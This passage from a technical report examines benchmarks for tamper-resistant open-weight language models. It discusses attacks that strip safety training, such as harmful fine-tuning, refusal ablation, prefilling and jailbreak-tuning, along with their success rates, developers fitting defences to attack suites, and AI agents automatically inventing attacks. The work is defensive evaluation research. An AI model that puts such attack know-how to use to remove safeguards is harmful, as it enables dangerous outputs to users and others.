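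*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that other existing attacks did better than AutoAttack against a simple detector that examines the frequency patterns in a picture. This doesn't discredit RobustBench's ranking, which covers classifiers and not detectors, but it shows that a suite can be weaker against a defence that works in a way the suite's designers did not plan for.

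### Scores that fell on RobustBench

RobustBench publishes two scores for each entry, which show how often the suite overestimated robustness. Other attacks lowered the scores of 16 of the 98 defended classifiers in its main CIFAR-10 table. For 12 of these, the drop was at most 0.37 percentage points and came from the developers' own, more thorough tests. The other four fell by more than two points. They appear below with a fifth case from RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes.

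| Entry | AutoAttack score | Lowest known score | Fall, in points | Lowest known score of the classifier it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 | none |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, smaller CIFAR-10 version | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 2.53 | 42.66% |
| MeanSparse, larger CIFAR-10 version | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 | 73.71% |

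MeanSparse had the highest AutoAttack score in both tables but lost first place in both. All four additions to existing classifiers ended up below the classifiers they were meant to improve. RobustBench gave its warning flag to k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE, but not to any of the MeanSparse entries.

Fitting to AutoAttack can't explain every case. The k-winners-take-all defence appeared at about the same time as AutoAttack, and its developers designed it to make gradients useless to any attacker. The neural ODE and MeanSparse came later, so their developers could have chosen designs by their AutoAttack scores, but the scores alone can't show whether they did.

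The scores of 82 entries never fell, either because AutoAttack measured their robustness well or because nobody tried hard to find a stronger attack. The table doesn't show which. Still, a method that most developers have built on for years has probably attracted more attacks than an obscure one, and the adversarially trained classifiers have held up well.

### The weakened-attack experiment

Research on tamper-resistant open-weight models has no collection of results as large as RobustBench to count. However, Hossain and colleagues in effect imitated fitting defences to a standard attack suite by tuning Booster and a simplified version of TAR against one deliberately weak fine-tuning attack.

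After the weak attack, tuned Booster held the StrongREJECT score to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but on the base version of Llama-3-8B, tuning Booster lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither defence withstood the full-strength attack on any model. A leaderboard based only on the weak attack would have shown Booster as almost completely effective on Qwen3-8B.

This is weaker evidence of fitting than it first appears. Hossain and colleagues searched for new weak-attack settings after tuning the defence, so the 0.07 does not depend on one particular configuration, and Booster does resist that kind of small attack on Qwen3-8B. The full-strength attack was stronger as well as new, so a defence could fail against it simply because the attacker had a larger budget. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also reduced the model's general ability less than the default version did.

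A cleaner experiment would use two attacks that are about equally effective against the undefended model. The evaluators would tune the defence against one and test it against both. If the defence lowered the hazard score by 0.40 under the attack it was tuned against and by 0.10 under the other, only a quarter of the improvement would have carried over. TamperBench already has several attacks of similar average strength, so the experiment would need new training runs but no new attacks.

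### Defences that resisted only fine-tuning

SEAM and TAR are designed to resist a whole class of attacks, fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested them with two attacks that need little compute and no training, one of which was refusal ablation. On the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refusal ablation alone produced harmful answers to 85% to 97% of requests, depending on the test set. With SEAM, the range was 73% to 96%, only a small improvement.

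TAR did better, at 26% on one test set and 62% on another. Its result on a third is unclear, because the paper reports 33% in one table and 77% in another for what seems to be the same test. The scoring favours the attacker, since it counts a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack works on it. But when Kuo and colleagues picked ten versions in advance, those ten still achieved on average about 85% of the success rate of all 96, so the scoring doesn't explain the failures.

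*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, found the same weakness in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and in a model whose developers had built safety into pretraining. It recommends testing models before release against changes to their prompts, internal representations and weights.

Kuo and colleagues responded by adding simulated refusal ablation to the defence training. This reduced the success of both attacks, and of the two combined, by 10% to 20%. The improvement against the other attack is encouraging because the training had not simulated it, but it is small. The new defence will also need testing against attacks its developers did not anticipate.

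### Would a fixed suite have caught these failures?

Existing attacks were mostly enough to expose the weaknesses of these defences. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques and concluded that the developers' methods were at fault, not the available tools. Kuo and colleagues also used well-known attacks, but nobody had systematically tried them on these defences. AutoAttack lowered nearly all the published scores that Croce and Hein checked, without any adaptation.

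TamperBench has done something similar for language models. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences with their default settings and ran the suite. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and no expert had to study those four to discover this.

The lack of a common suite also encourages developers to fit their defences to particular attacks, because they can choose both. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to game their evaluations with superficial safeguards.

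These arguments justify having a suite, but they rely mostly on defences designed before the suite existed, which could not have been fitted to it. The evidence therefore supports using a fixed suite to catch today's weak defences, but we can infer much less from it about the defences developers will build once a good rank brings publications and funding. Using known techniques is also different from running a fixed list of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had to combine familiar tools differently for each defence, and refusal ablation, though familiar, was not among TamperBench's nine attacks. A fixed suite is a sensible minimum, but the leading entries need further testing.

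### Keeping some attacks secret

The maintainers could also run secret attacks and publish only the scores. Open weights make this easy, because the maintainers can test any released checkpoint without the developer's help. A defence that does well on the public attacks but badly on the secret ones has probably been fitted to the suite, provided both sets work about equally well against the undefended model.

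The hidden attacks would have to differ in kind from the public ones. Harmful fine-tuning with a new dataset would mainly test whether the developer had fitted the defence to the old dataset, and it would have missed the weakness in SEAM. The number of known attack classes is limited, so developers could guess some of the hidden ones. Secrecy would still achieve its aim if they responded by making their defences broader.

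Keeping attacks secret becomes less effective as developers make more submissions. A developer who submits 20 versions and keeps the one that scores best on the hidden attacks is tuning to those attacks, as in the calculation above. The maintainers should limit each team to a few submissions a year, and could report hidden scores only in coarse bands.

Keeping the attack secret makes results much harder to reproduce, because outsiders can't repeat a test they can't see. They also have to trust that the maintainers gave every entry the same attack and made no coding mistake like the one in the original tests of RepNoise. The maintainers could reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack code at the start and giving the code to a second team. When they retire the attack and release it, anyone could check that the code matches the fingerprint and rerun the old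 tests.

### Adaptive evaluation of the leading entries

Someone who studies a defence and designs an attack for it will often find more weaknesses than any fixed suite, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR. This takes too much expert time to do for every leaderboard entry. The maintainers also cannot rely on volunteers alone, since too few came forward for the RobustML site.

The maintainers can settle the top places without testing every entry. A new attack can only worsen an entry's worst-case score, so an entry that already ranks below a thoroughly tested one can't overtake it. The maintainers would attack the leader, update its score, and repeat this with the highest-ranked untested entry until the top places contain only tested entries. In the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench, seven evaluations would have settled the top five places, if each had found the lowest score now known. One MeanSparse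 entry and the neural ODE would have dropped out, leaving the other five classifiers as the top five.

Other researchers can rerun an adaptive attack if its designer publishes the code, but they can't reproduce the effort that went into designing it. An expert may spend a month attacking one defence while a student spends a week on another, and the second may then rank higher only because the student missed something. Each result should therefore come with the time spent and a list of failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also describe their failed attempts, because earlier papers usually showed only the final attack and not how anyone had found it.

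### Automated adaptive attacks

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work of designing adaptive attacks in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, a year after Tramèr and colleagues argued that such attacks can't be automated. Their program first looks for an easier version of the classifier to attack, by removing components or replacing them with smoother approximations. It then tries combinations of attack algorithms, settings and measures of error on a small sample of pictures, keeps the best quarter of the combinations, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack remains. Next it searches for a second attack that works on the pictures the first one missed.

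On 10 of 24 defences, this program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the rest, it did about as well or slightly better. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can only recombine building blocks people have supplied, and that inventing a new kind of attack still took human creativity. Anyone can download and run the program, so its results are much easier to reproduce than an expert's work. However, it can limit how long an attack runs, so a faster computer may get a different result.

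A similar program for language models could search over combinations of known weight attacks, not just the settings of each one. Eliminating attacks after short trial runs would need care, because some defences delay the rise in harmfulness without preventing it, and an attack that fails at first could succeed later.

AI agents can go further, because they can read a paper and write new code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for each of 75 image defences and asked for adversarial images that defeat it. One agent defeated 75% of the 24 textbook defences but only 13% of the 51 real ones, where the best agent managed 21%. Giving agents the paper that described a successful attack did not help much, so their main difficulty seems to have been carrying out the attack in messy research code. The researchers also struggled with the code. They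 got the defences from only 46 of 211 suitable papers to run, and most of the failures were due to outdated software and missing instructions.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly invent an attack algorithm, test it and build on the results without human help. Their algorithms beat more than 30 existing ones, even when those were tuned automatically. Against an open-weight safety model from OpenAI, the new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of requests about weapons of mass destruction that the agents had not used during development, compared with at most 50% for earlier algorithms. *Claudini* argues that every evaluation of a defence should include at least this kind of automated research.

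*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) tested whether such discoveries last. Agents searched for weaknesses in other AI agents, and the researchers then froze the resulting attacks and tried them on new cases. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best competing search method. Part of that advantage could have come from using a more capable model to find the attacks, so the researchers repeated some tests with the same model for every method. Agent-driven search still led in two of three scenarios and tied for first in the third.

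Both 2026 studies attacked models through their inputs without changing the weights. Agents that can invent input attacks can probably invent weight attacks too, but the experiments will need more compute, because testing an idea may take several training runs. An agent that tried 100 ideas with ten runs each would need 1,000 runs for a single defence, about three times as many as TamperBench uses for one model. That is practical for a few leading entries but not for all of them.

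An agent's search is hard to repeat, since a second run may take a different path and the company behind the agent may withdraw the model. But the attack it finds is ordinary code, which other evaluators can rerun. The maintainers should save the code, the name of the agent and the budget, and test competing entries with the same agent and budget. Otherwise a defence tested against last year's agent would have an unfair advantage over one tested against this year's.

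Publishing attack code is a harder decision for open-weight models than it was for image models. *Claudini* came with all its attacks, which lets anyone check the results. But the code for a new weight attack would also let people remove safeguards from models that nobody can withdraw. For attacks much more harmful than those already public, the maintainers could publish the score and a general description, and share the code only with other evaluators who agree to check it.

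## Adding attacks and re-scoring old entries

When maintainers add a newly discovered attack to the suite, they also have to run it on the old entries and update their published scores. Otherwise, older defences keep scores from an easier test and look better than they are.

### From a proposal to a new score

A new attack could reach the leaderboard in seven steps.

1. Somebody proposes the attack and supplies its code, its data and results on at least one public checkpoint. A secret attack that the maintainers are retiring could enter the same way.
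2. A second person reproduces the results and measures how much compute the attack uses.
3. The maintainers test for redundancy by checking whether the attack raises any entry's worst-case score by more than repeated runs differ.
4. If it does, they admit the attack and fix its search ranges and number of trials.
5. They release a new numbered version of the attack suite.
6. They re-score the old entries.
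7. They publish the old and new scores side by side, each with its version number.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, which leads to bugs or unnoticed losses in attack strength. A weakened copy might fail a leaderboard's redundancy test, and the maintainers would then reject a useful attack because of a coding mistake. Hossain and colleagues made this kind of check on defences they had re-implemented. They attacked an ordinary Llama-2-7B model and a copy defended with Booster, and found that the defence lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.18 to 0.03.

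*RobustBench* has a different condition for changing its standard test: it says it will adopt a new attack that needs no tuning and consistently beats AutoAttack on a wide range of models with a similar amount of compute. In April 2026 the main table still used AutoAttack. The condition makes sense for replacing a whole suite, but it is too strict for adding to one, because it would exclude attacks that work on only a few defences.

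### Why a worst-case score can only rise

Let W(m, S) be the worst-case hazard score of model m under suite S, and let s(a, m) be its score after a new attack a. Adding the attack gives

W(m, S + a) = max[ W(m, S), s(a, m) ] ≥ W(m, S).

The score rises if the new attack does more harm than every old one and otherwise stays the same. A published score is therefore a lower bound on the harm an attacker with the same budget could do, unless measurement error pushes it above the true score.

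This works only if the maintainers change nothing else. A stricter utility constraint or a different grader could lower a score, and so could removing an attack. If the maintainers drop an attack to save compute, they should still count its old results, because attackers can still use it. If the score is an average instead, adding an attack that does little harm lowers it, so a defence would seem to improve just because somebody tested it more.

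Scores from different versions of the suite are not comparable, as these invented results illustrate. Version 1 contains only fine-tuning attacks, and version 2 adds refusal ablation. Developers submitted defences A and B before the change and C after it.

| Defence | Worst case, version 1 | Refusal ablation alone | Worst case, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
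| C | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A beats B under version 1 but loses to it under version 2. If the maintainers kept the old scores for A and B and added C's new one, the table would show 0.62 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.75 for C. A would rank first, although it is the weakest of the three under the full suite.

Version 2 includes every attack in version 1, so the maintainers can work out C's version 1 score and compare all three on the older test. That comparison is fair, but it leaves out A's result on the new attack.

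### What re-scoring costs

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with eight swept attacks and 40 trials of each, which makes

21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 runs.

One more swept attack would add 21 × 40 = 840 runs. A leaderboard that also listed the researchers' own 21 defended models would need 13,440 runs, plus 1,680 for each new attack.

If each run takes one processor-hour, including scoring, and an hour costs $6, running a new attack on the first 21 models costs about $5,000, and running the whole suite on them costs about $40,000. By this rough estimate, re-scoring is affordable for a small leaderboard, but it becomes harder as the leaderboard grows. With 98 entries, as in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table, one new attack would take 3,920 runs.

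The maintainers could reduce the work in several ways.

| Method | Runs for one new attack on 21 models | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full sweep of every entry | 840 | nothing |
| Full sweep of the five leading entries | 200 | lower entries keep scores from an older version |
| Five transferred settings on every entry | 105 | settings that suit a particular defence |
| Stopping each sweep at the first success | about 207, if one trial in ten succeeds | exact scores for entries that fail |

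Re-scoring the leading entries first determines the top places soonest, as it does with adaptive attacks. Lower entries should keep their old version number until somebody re-scores them.

Transferring settings means reusing the attack settings that did the most harm to similar models. Any harm found this way is real, so it is still a lower bound on the harm an attacker can do. But a defence can change which learning rate works best for the attack, as Glarou and Jaggi found, so a defence that survives five transferred settings hasn't passed the full test.

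Early stopping requires a definition of failure, such as a hazard score above 0.8 with general ability mostly intact. The leaderboard would then list a failed entry as "at least 0.8". The maintainers could also skip new attacks on entries that failed under an earlier version. If failure meant a score above 0.74, they could skip the new attack on all 21 models in TamperBench, because all of them already score higher. This would save 840 runs, but the maintainers would learn nothing about how the new attack compares with the old ones.

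The best option seems to be to try five transferred settings on every entry and then run a full sweep on the five leading entries. That takes 305 runs, a little over a third of the full number, and most of them are on the leading entries, where the results could change the top of the ranking.

### What to archive

To re-score an entry years later, or to find out why its score changed, the maintainers would need to have kept:

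- the defended checkpoint and the undefended original, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each;
- the attack code, the random seeds and the exact versions of all software libraries;
- the training data and test questions as files, since a dataset can change while its name stays the same;
- the grading model and its instructions;
- every answer from every tampered model, including those from trials that were not the most harmful;
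- the weights of the most harmful permitted model from each attack.

Software versions can affect scores. When RobustBench added a larger image collection, the same classifier's accuracy varied by up to 0.16 percentage points depending on the versions of two standard libraries. The RobustBench code now specifies one exact revision of AutoAttack and automatically tests whether each classifier's ordinary accuracy still matches the stored record. A leaderboard for open-weight models could copy these tests directly.

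Storage is cheap compared with the runs. Each TamperBench run produces 313 answers to StrongREJECT questions and 560 to MMLU-Pro questions, so 6,720 runs produce about 5.9 million answers, or about 12 gigabytes at 2,000 characters each. Three of the eight swept attacks change all of a model's weights, so keeping the most harmful version of each model from each of these attacks means storing 63 complete models. That takes about one terabyte if every model has 8 billion parameters. The other five attacks train only small adapters.

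The maintainers should share this part of the archive only with evaluators who need it to check a result, because it would contain tampered models and many harmful answers.

### When the grader disappears

TamperBench's main results depend on GPT-4o-mini, which the maintainers can't archive because it runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could change the model or withdraw it. The maintainers can keep StrongREJECT's small grader indefinitely, because it is a fine-tuned version of Google's open-weight Gemma.

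Hossain and colleagues' results with both graders show how having to switch graders could distort a comparison, even if the attacks and models stayed the same. Suppose the maintainers scored the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the large grader (0.85), lost access to that grader, and scored the version defended with CRL with the small one (0.70). CRL would seem to reduce harm by 0.15, but the reduction is 0.06 when the small grader scores both models and zero when the large one does. If they tested the two models in the opposite order, CRL would seem to increase harm, from 0.76 to 0.85.

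Subtracting a constant from the old scores wouldn't fix this, because the gap between the graders varied by model. The small grader's average was 0.09 lower than the large one's for the undefended Llama model, 0.15 lower for CRL and 0.14 lower for Qwen3-4B.

The maintainers can solve most of the problem by saving the raw answers and regrading them with the new grader. They should do this for all 40 trials of each attack, because a different trial may score as the most harmful under the new grader. Even then, the result won't quite match a new sweep, because TamperBench's search uses the grader's scores to choose which settings to try next. A different grader might have led it to more harmful settings that the original search never tried.

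It would be sensible to start with two graders, one of them open-weight, and publish both scores. If one becomes unavailable, the other still covers every entry. Saved answers are also useful for finding grading errors. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model regrade the MMLU-Pro answers, it agreed with their simple grading program 98.4% of the time, and TAR was the only model for which the difference mattered.

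### How other leaderboards changed their tests

In June 2024, the model-hosting company Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by general ability. The company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached human scores on several tests, some had probably trained on the test questions or similar ones, and some tests contained errors. In one mathematics test, the scoring program stopped reading an answer at the first colon, which penalised models that wrote at length. Some models that had scored zero for this reason did well on the new mathematics test.

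Hugging Face ran the first version of its leaderboard on one fixed revision of the evaluation code so that every model was tested the same way. The public code kept changing, and people who ran newer revisions got results that didn't match the leaderboard. Keeping to one revision makes entries comparable, but outsiders can reproduce the scores only if they can still get that revision and run it.

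The new version also changed the scoring formula so that random guessing counts as zero. In Hugging Face's example, one model scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while another scores 10 and 40. The first model leads on plain averages, 26 to 25, but trails under the new formula, about 2 to 5. A version number therefore has to cover the formula as well as the tests.

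Old scores couldn't carry over to the new tests, so Hugging Face had to run the models again. It started with models its maintainers chose and let users vote on which to run next. The *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* preserves the earlier results in about 7,000 datasets, but at least one user who relied on them complained in the discussion *Archive of the last leaderboard* that they couldn't find them. A link from each current entry to its older scores would have helped.

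The second version needed a large correction too. According to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because the marking program had rejected correct mathematics answers written in an unexpected format. The average mathematics score rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. About a month later, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard had been retired. Hugging Face now lists it as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

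Adding attacks to a leaderboard of worst-case scores wouldn't require starting again in this way, because the old results remain valid as lower bounds. Mistakes like the one in February 2025 would still need correcting, and those corrections can move scores in either direction.

RobustBench has avoided both restarts and full re-scoring by keeping a column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each entry. This takes little work, but the scores in that column don't come from a common test. In the CIFAR-100 table, RobustBench credits an attack called MALT with the lowest score for two of the 38 entries. MALT lowered one from 42.67% to 42.66% and the other from 38.83% to 38.77%. The other scores come from different attacks, and the table doesn't show whether anyone tried MALT on those entries. RobustBench is still online, but its maintainers now rarely update it.

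Two other benchmarks were designed to change. LiveBench, a test of general ability, regularly replaces some of its questions so that models are less likely to have trained on the answers. TamperBench can use LiveBench's coding questions as one of its ability tests, and anyone who uses them needs to record which release they came from. Dynabench collected its data in rounds. People wrote examples that the current model got wrong, and researchers trained a new model on them, which became the target for the next round. Because each round had a different target and different examples, scores from different rounds can't be compared directly. Attacks and defences for open-weight models develop in much the same way, but an attack suite that keeps its old attacks when it adds new ones avoids this problem.

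Even large organisations stop maintaining leaderboards. The research institute Ai2 announced on its *Leaderboards* page that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025, keep past results visible and accept no new submissions. The maintainers of a tamper-resistance leaderboard should plan for this by depositing the archive with a second organisation and putting the date of the last re-scoring at the top of the table.

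### Who pays and who decides

Donated computing has been enough so far. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, provided the computing for TamperBench, and the Open LLM Leaderboard used spare time on Hugging Face's research machines. Re-scoring has to happen soon after a new attack appears, so spare machine time is poorly suited to it.

A leaderboard that starts with 21 entries, accepts 20 more in a year and then adds two attacks would need 6,400 runs for the new entries and 3,280 to run the new attacks on all 41. At $6 a run, that comes to about $58,000. Salaries for the people who reproduce attacks and fix code would probably cost more. Charging developers a fee would discourage university teams, and funding from companies whose models are listed would create a conflict of interest. A foundation or a public AI safety institute would be a better sponsor.

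Conflicts of interest will arise because the field is small. Two of the researchers behind TamperBench also worked on CRL, a third worked on latent adversarial training, and a fourth helped develop jailbreak-tuning, the attack that did the most harm. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, and CRL did poorly. But on a permanent leaderboard, researchers with such ties would decide whether to admit an attack that might ruin their own entry's score.

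The maintainers should publish the admission threshold before anyone proposes an attack, and nobody should vote on an attack that affects their own defence. Public voting would be fine for choosing the order of evaluations, which is how Hugging Face used it, but it would be a bad way to admit attacks, because developers could vote against the ones that break their defences.

### Corrected and withdrawn entries

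Developers will sometimes fix a defence after submitting it, as Tamirisa and colleagues did when they released version 2 of TAR. The maintainers should treat the corrected checkpoint as a new entry, run the whole current suite on it, and mark the old one as superseded. If they overwrote the old entry, earlier papers would seem to report the wrong score, and readers couldn't see whether the correction had helped. Corrections should count towards a team's yearly limit on submissions, or developers could use them to tune a defence to the suite.

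The fingerprint of each checkpoint also helps prevent a leaderboard from listing a version of a model that differs from the public release. This happened on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes, which listed an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick instead of the released one. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The operators added the public version, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed their rules. Operators of a leaderboard for open-weight models can avoid this problem by downloading the public weights themselves and testing only those.

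A developer may also want to withdraw an entry, perhaps because a new attack has broken it. The maintainers should keep the scores and mark the entry as withdrawn, with the reason. If they deleted such entries, the table would gradually lose its failures and make tamper resistance look more successful than it is. If a licence requires the maintainers to stop distributing the weights, they can still keep the fingerprint and the results. If they can no longer run the model, its score stays fixed at the last suite version they tested it on, and they should leave it out of any ranking based on a later version.

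## Whether rankings on small models hold for larger ones and other families

The re-scoring estimates are based on about one processor-hour per run, which is realistic only for models with around 8 billion parameters. A run on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about nine times as much compute, so the maintainers would have to rank defences mostly on small models. Researchers already use small models to choose between ideas. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, compared seven training objectives for their defence on models with 113 million parameters. A developer who plans to release a much larger model needs to know whether such results hold at that size.

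Model size could affect whether tampering works at all, which defence is best, and how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard. These need separate tests, because tampering could work at every size while the ranking of defences changes completely, or the ranking could stay the same while removal takes a hundred times more effort.

### Tampering still works on large models

Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on two larger models and compared the StrongREJECT scores with those of 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

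| Attack | 8-billion-parameter model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank harmful fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| Low-rank harmful fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher partly because it refused fewer requests. A refusal scores zero, so with a score of 0.93 it can have refused at most 7% of them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% on average across the malicious attacks, which would have limited its score to 0.90 even if all its other answers were perfect.

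This evidence covers only two large models, neither with a tamper-resistance defence. It suggests that ordinary refusal training fails at these sizes, but it doesn't show whether TAR or SEAM would protect a 70-billion-parameter model.

Ordinary safeguards also fail on larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests when their safeguards were intact, but they complied with up to 95% after tampering. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also removed the safeguards of commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. The companies don't publish these models' sizes, but greater capability evidently didn't make them more resistant.

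### Why small models look safer

Very small models often have lower StrongREJECT scores after tampering, which could be mistaken for resistance. Hossain and colleagues checked this by examining the score's components separately. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, but they refused nearly the same share of requests, 12% and 10%. Dividing each score by the share of requests answered gives an average answer quality of about 0.86 for the small model and 0.93 for the large one. If the small model had refused only 10%, its score would have risen to just 0.78, so about three quarters of the gap comes from worse answers.

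A leaderboard that ranked models of all sizes together would give small models better scores for writing badly. Maintainers can avoid this by comparing each defended model with the undefended model it came from and publishing refusal rates next to the combined scores.

StrongREJECT also misses much of what a larger model adds, because its questions are easy. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses a rough measure that includes knowledge:

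effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate.

Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from around 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed these scores. If both models complied with 95% of requests after tampering, their dangerous capability (accuracy multiplied by compliance rate) would be 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards intact, most of the Llama models stayed below 0.05 on this measure whatever their size, so a developer who tested only intact models would miss the increase.

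The product probably understates the growth, since guessing alone gets 25% of the questions right. Correcting for guessing lowers 55% and 85% to 40% and 80%, so the largest model's score is twice the smallest's. However, the two factors come from different sets of questions, and a model that answers harmless multiple-choice questions well may still give poor answers to dangerous requests.

Large models also lose less general ability when attacked. Fine-tuning made the Llama models worse at answering harmless trivia questions, but the loss was smaller in larger models. A utility constraint may therefore rule out fewer attacks on a large model than on a small one.

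### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings of the same items are. The most common version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs to undo each of four defences at four model sizes. The table gives the results in millions of tokens, so a higher number means more resistance.

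| Defence | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Word-by-word filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering plus suppression in pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At 113 million parameters, suppression ranks first, RMU second, word-by-word filtering third and document filtering fourth. At 224 million, RMU and word-by-word filtering have changed places. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² is 2 and

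ρ = 1 − 6 · 2 / (4 · 15) = 0.8.

From 224 million parameters upwards the order never changes, so the correlation between any two of those columns is 1.

A correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement with only four defences. Four of the 24 possible rankings have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so unrelated rankings would agree this well one time in six. The swap could also be chance, since RMU and word-by-word filtering differed by only 0.01 million tokens at both sizes. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between defences. Suppression ranks first in every column, but its advantage over document filtering grows from 3-fold to 20-fold.

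### The order of SEAM and TAR at three sizes

Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM and TAR to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then attacked them with refusal ablation and prefilling, neither of which involves fine-tuning. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The figures are percentages of requests that got harmful answers.

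| Attack and defence | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation, undefended | 68 | 59 | 85 |
| Refusal ablation, SEAM | 38 | 41 | 73 |
| Refusal ablation, TAR | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| Prefilling, undefended | 30 | 37 | 20 |
| Prefilling, SEAM | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Prefilling, TAR | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Under refusal ablation, TAR does best and SEAM second at every size. But SEAM lowers the attack's success rate by 44% on the smallest model, 31% on the middle one and only 14% on the largest. Someone who tested SEAM only at 1 billion parameters would rank it correctly but greatly overestimate how well it protects an 8-billion-parameter model. Under prefilling, SEAM overtakes TAR at 8 billion parameters, but only by three percentage points.

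Model size may not explain all of this. Kuo and colleagues tried three versions of refusal ablation per layer and counted the best result, so models with more layers faced more attempts. They found that a few attempts were enough at all three sizes, so the extra attempts are a less likely explanation. They also trained SEAM for 2,000 steps, and a larger model might need more.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows a similar decline for a safeguard that prunes weights from the model. After harmless fine-tuning, pruning reduced the StrongREJECT score by 88% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 59% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32% on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because the Llama model is from a different family, only the two Qwen results isolate the effect of size. Their scores after pruning were 0.083 ± 0.032 and 0.153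 ± 0.042, and these ranges overlap slightly, so the decline is plausible but not well established.

### Results in different model families

In the best comparison across models, Hossain and colleagues applied their seven defences to three models of the same size, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two. Llama-3-8B is the base version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a defence that helps one model may not help even a closely related one.

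A rank correlation between these models would be nearly meaningless. Four of the seven defences made almost no difference on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B, so their order could easily be chance, and two others ruined the Llama models' general ability. Learning whether rankings transfer would require better defences.

TAR can do worse than no special defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared five methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three sets of attack data and three sets of test questions. TAR had the highest attack success rate in all nine combinations, reaching 91% in one of them, compared with 56% for ordinary safety training. The paper proposes a competing defence, and its version of TAR may not have suited a small Qwen model. Still, TAR would rank last on a leaderboard that used only this model, but might rank first among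 the defences that leave the model usable on one that used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

How well VAA works also depends on the model. This defence trains a model to stay safe when its weights change slightly. Zloczower and colleagues found that it kept harmfulness low throughout their attacks on Zephyr. On Llama-3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defended model ended with nearly the same harmfulness as the undefended one.

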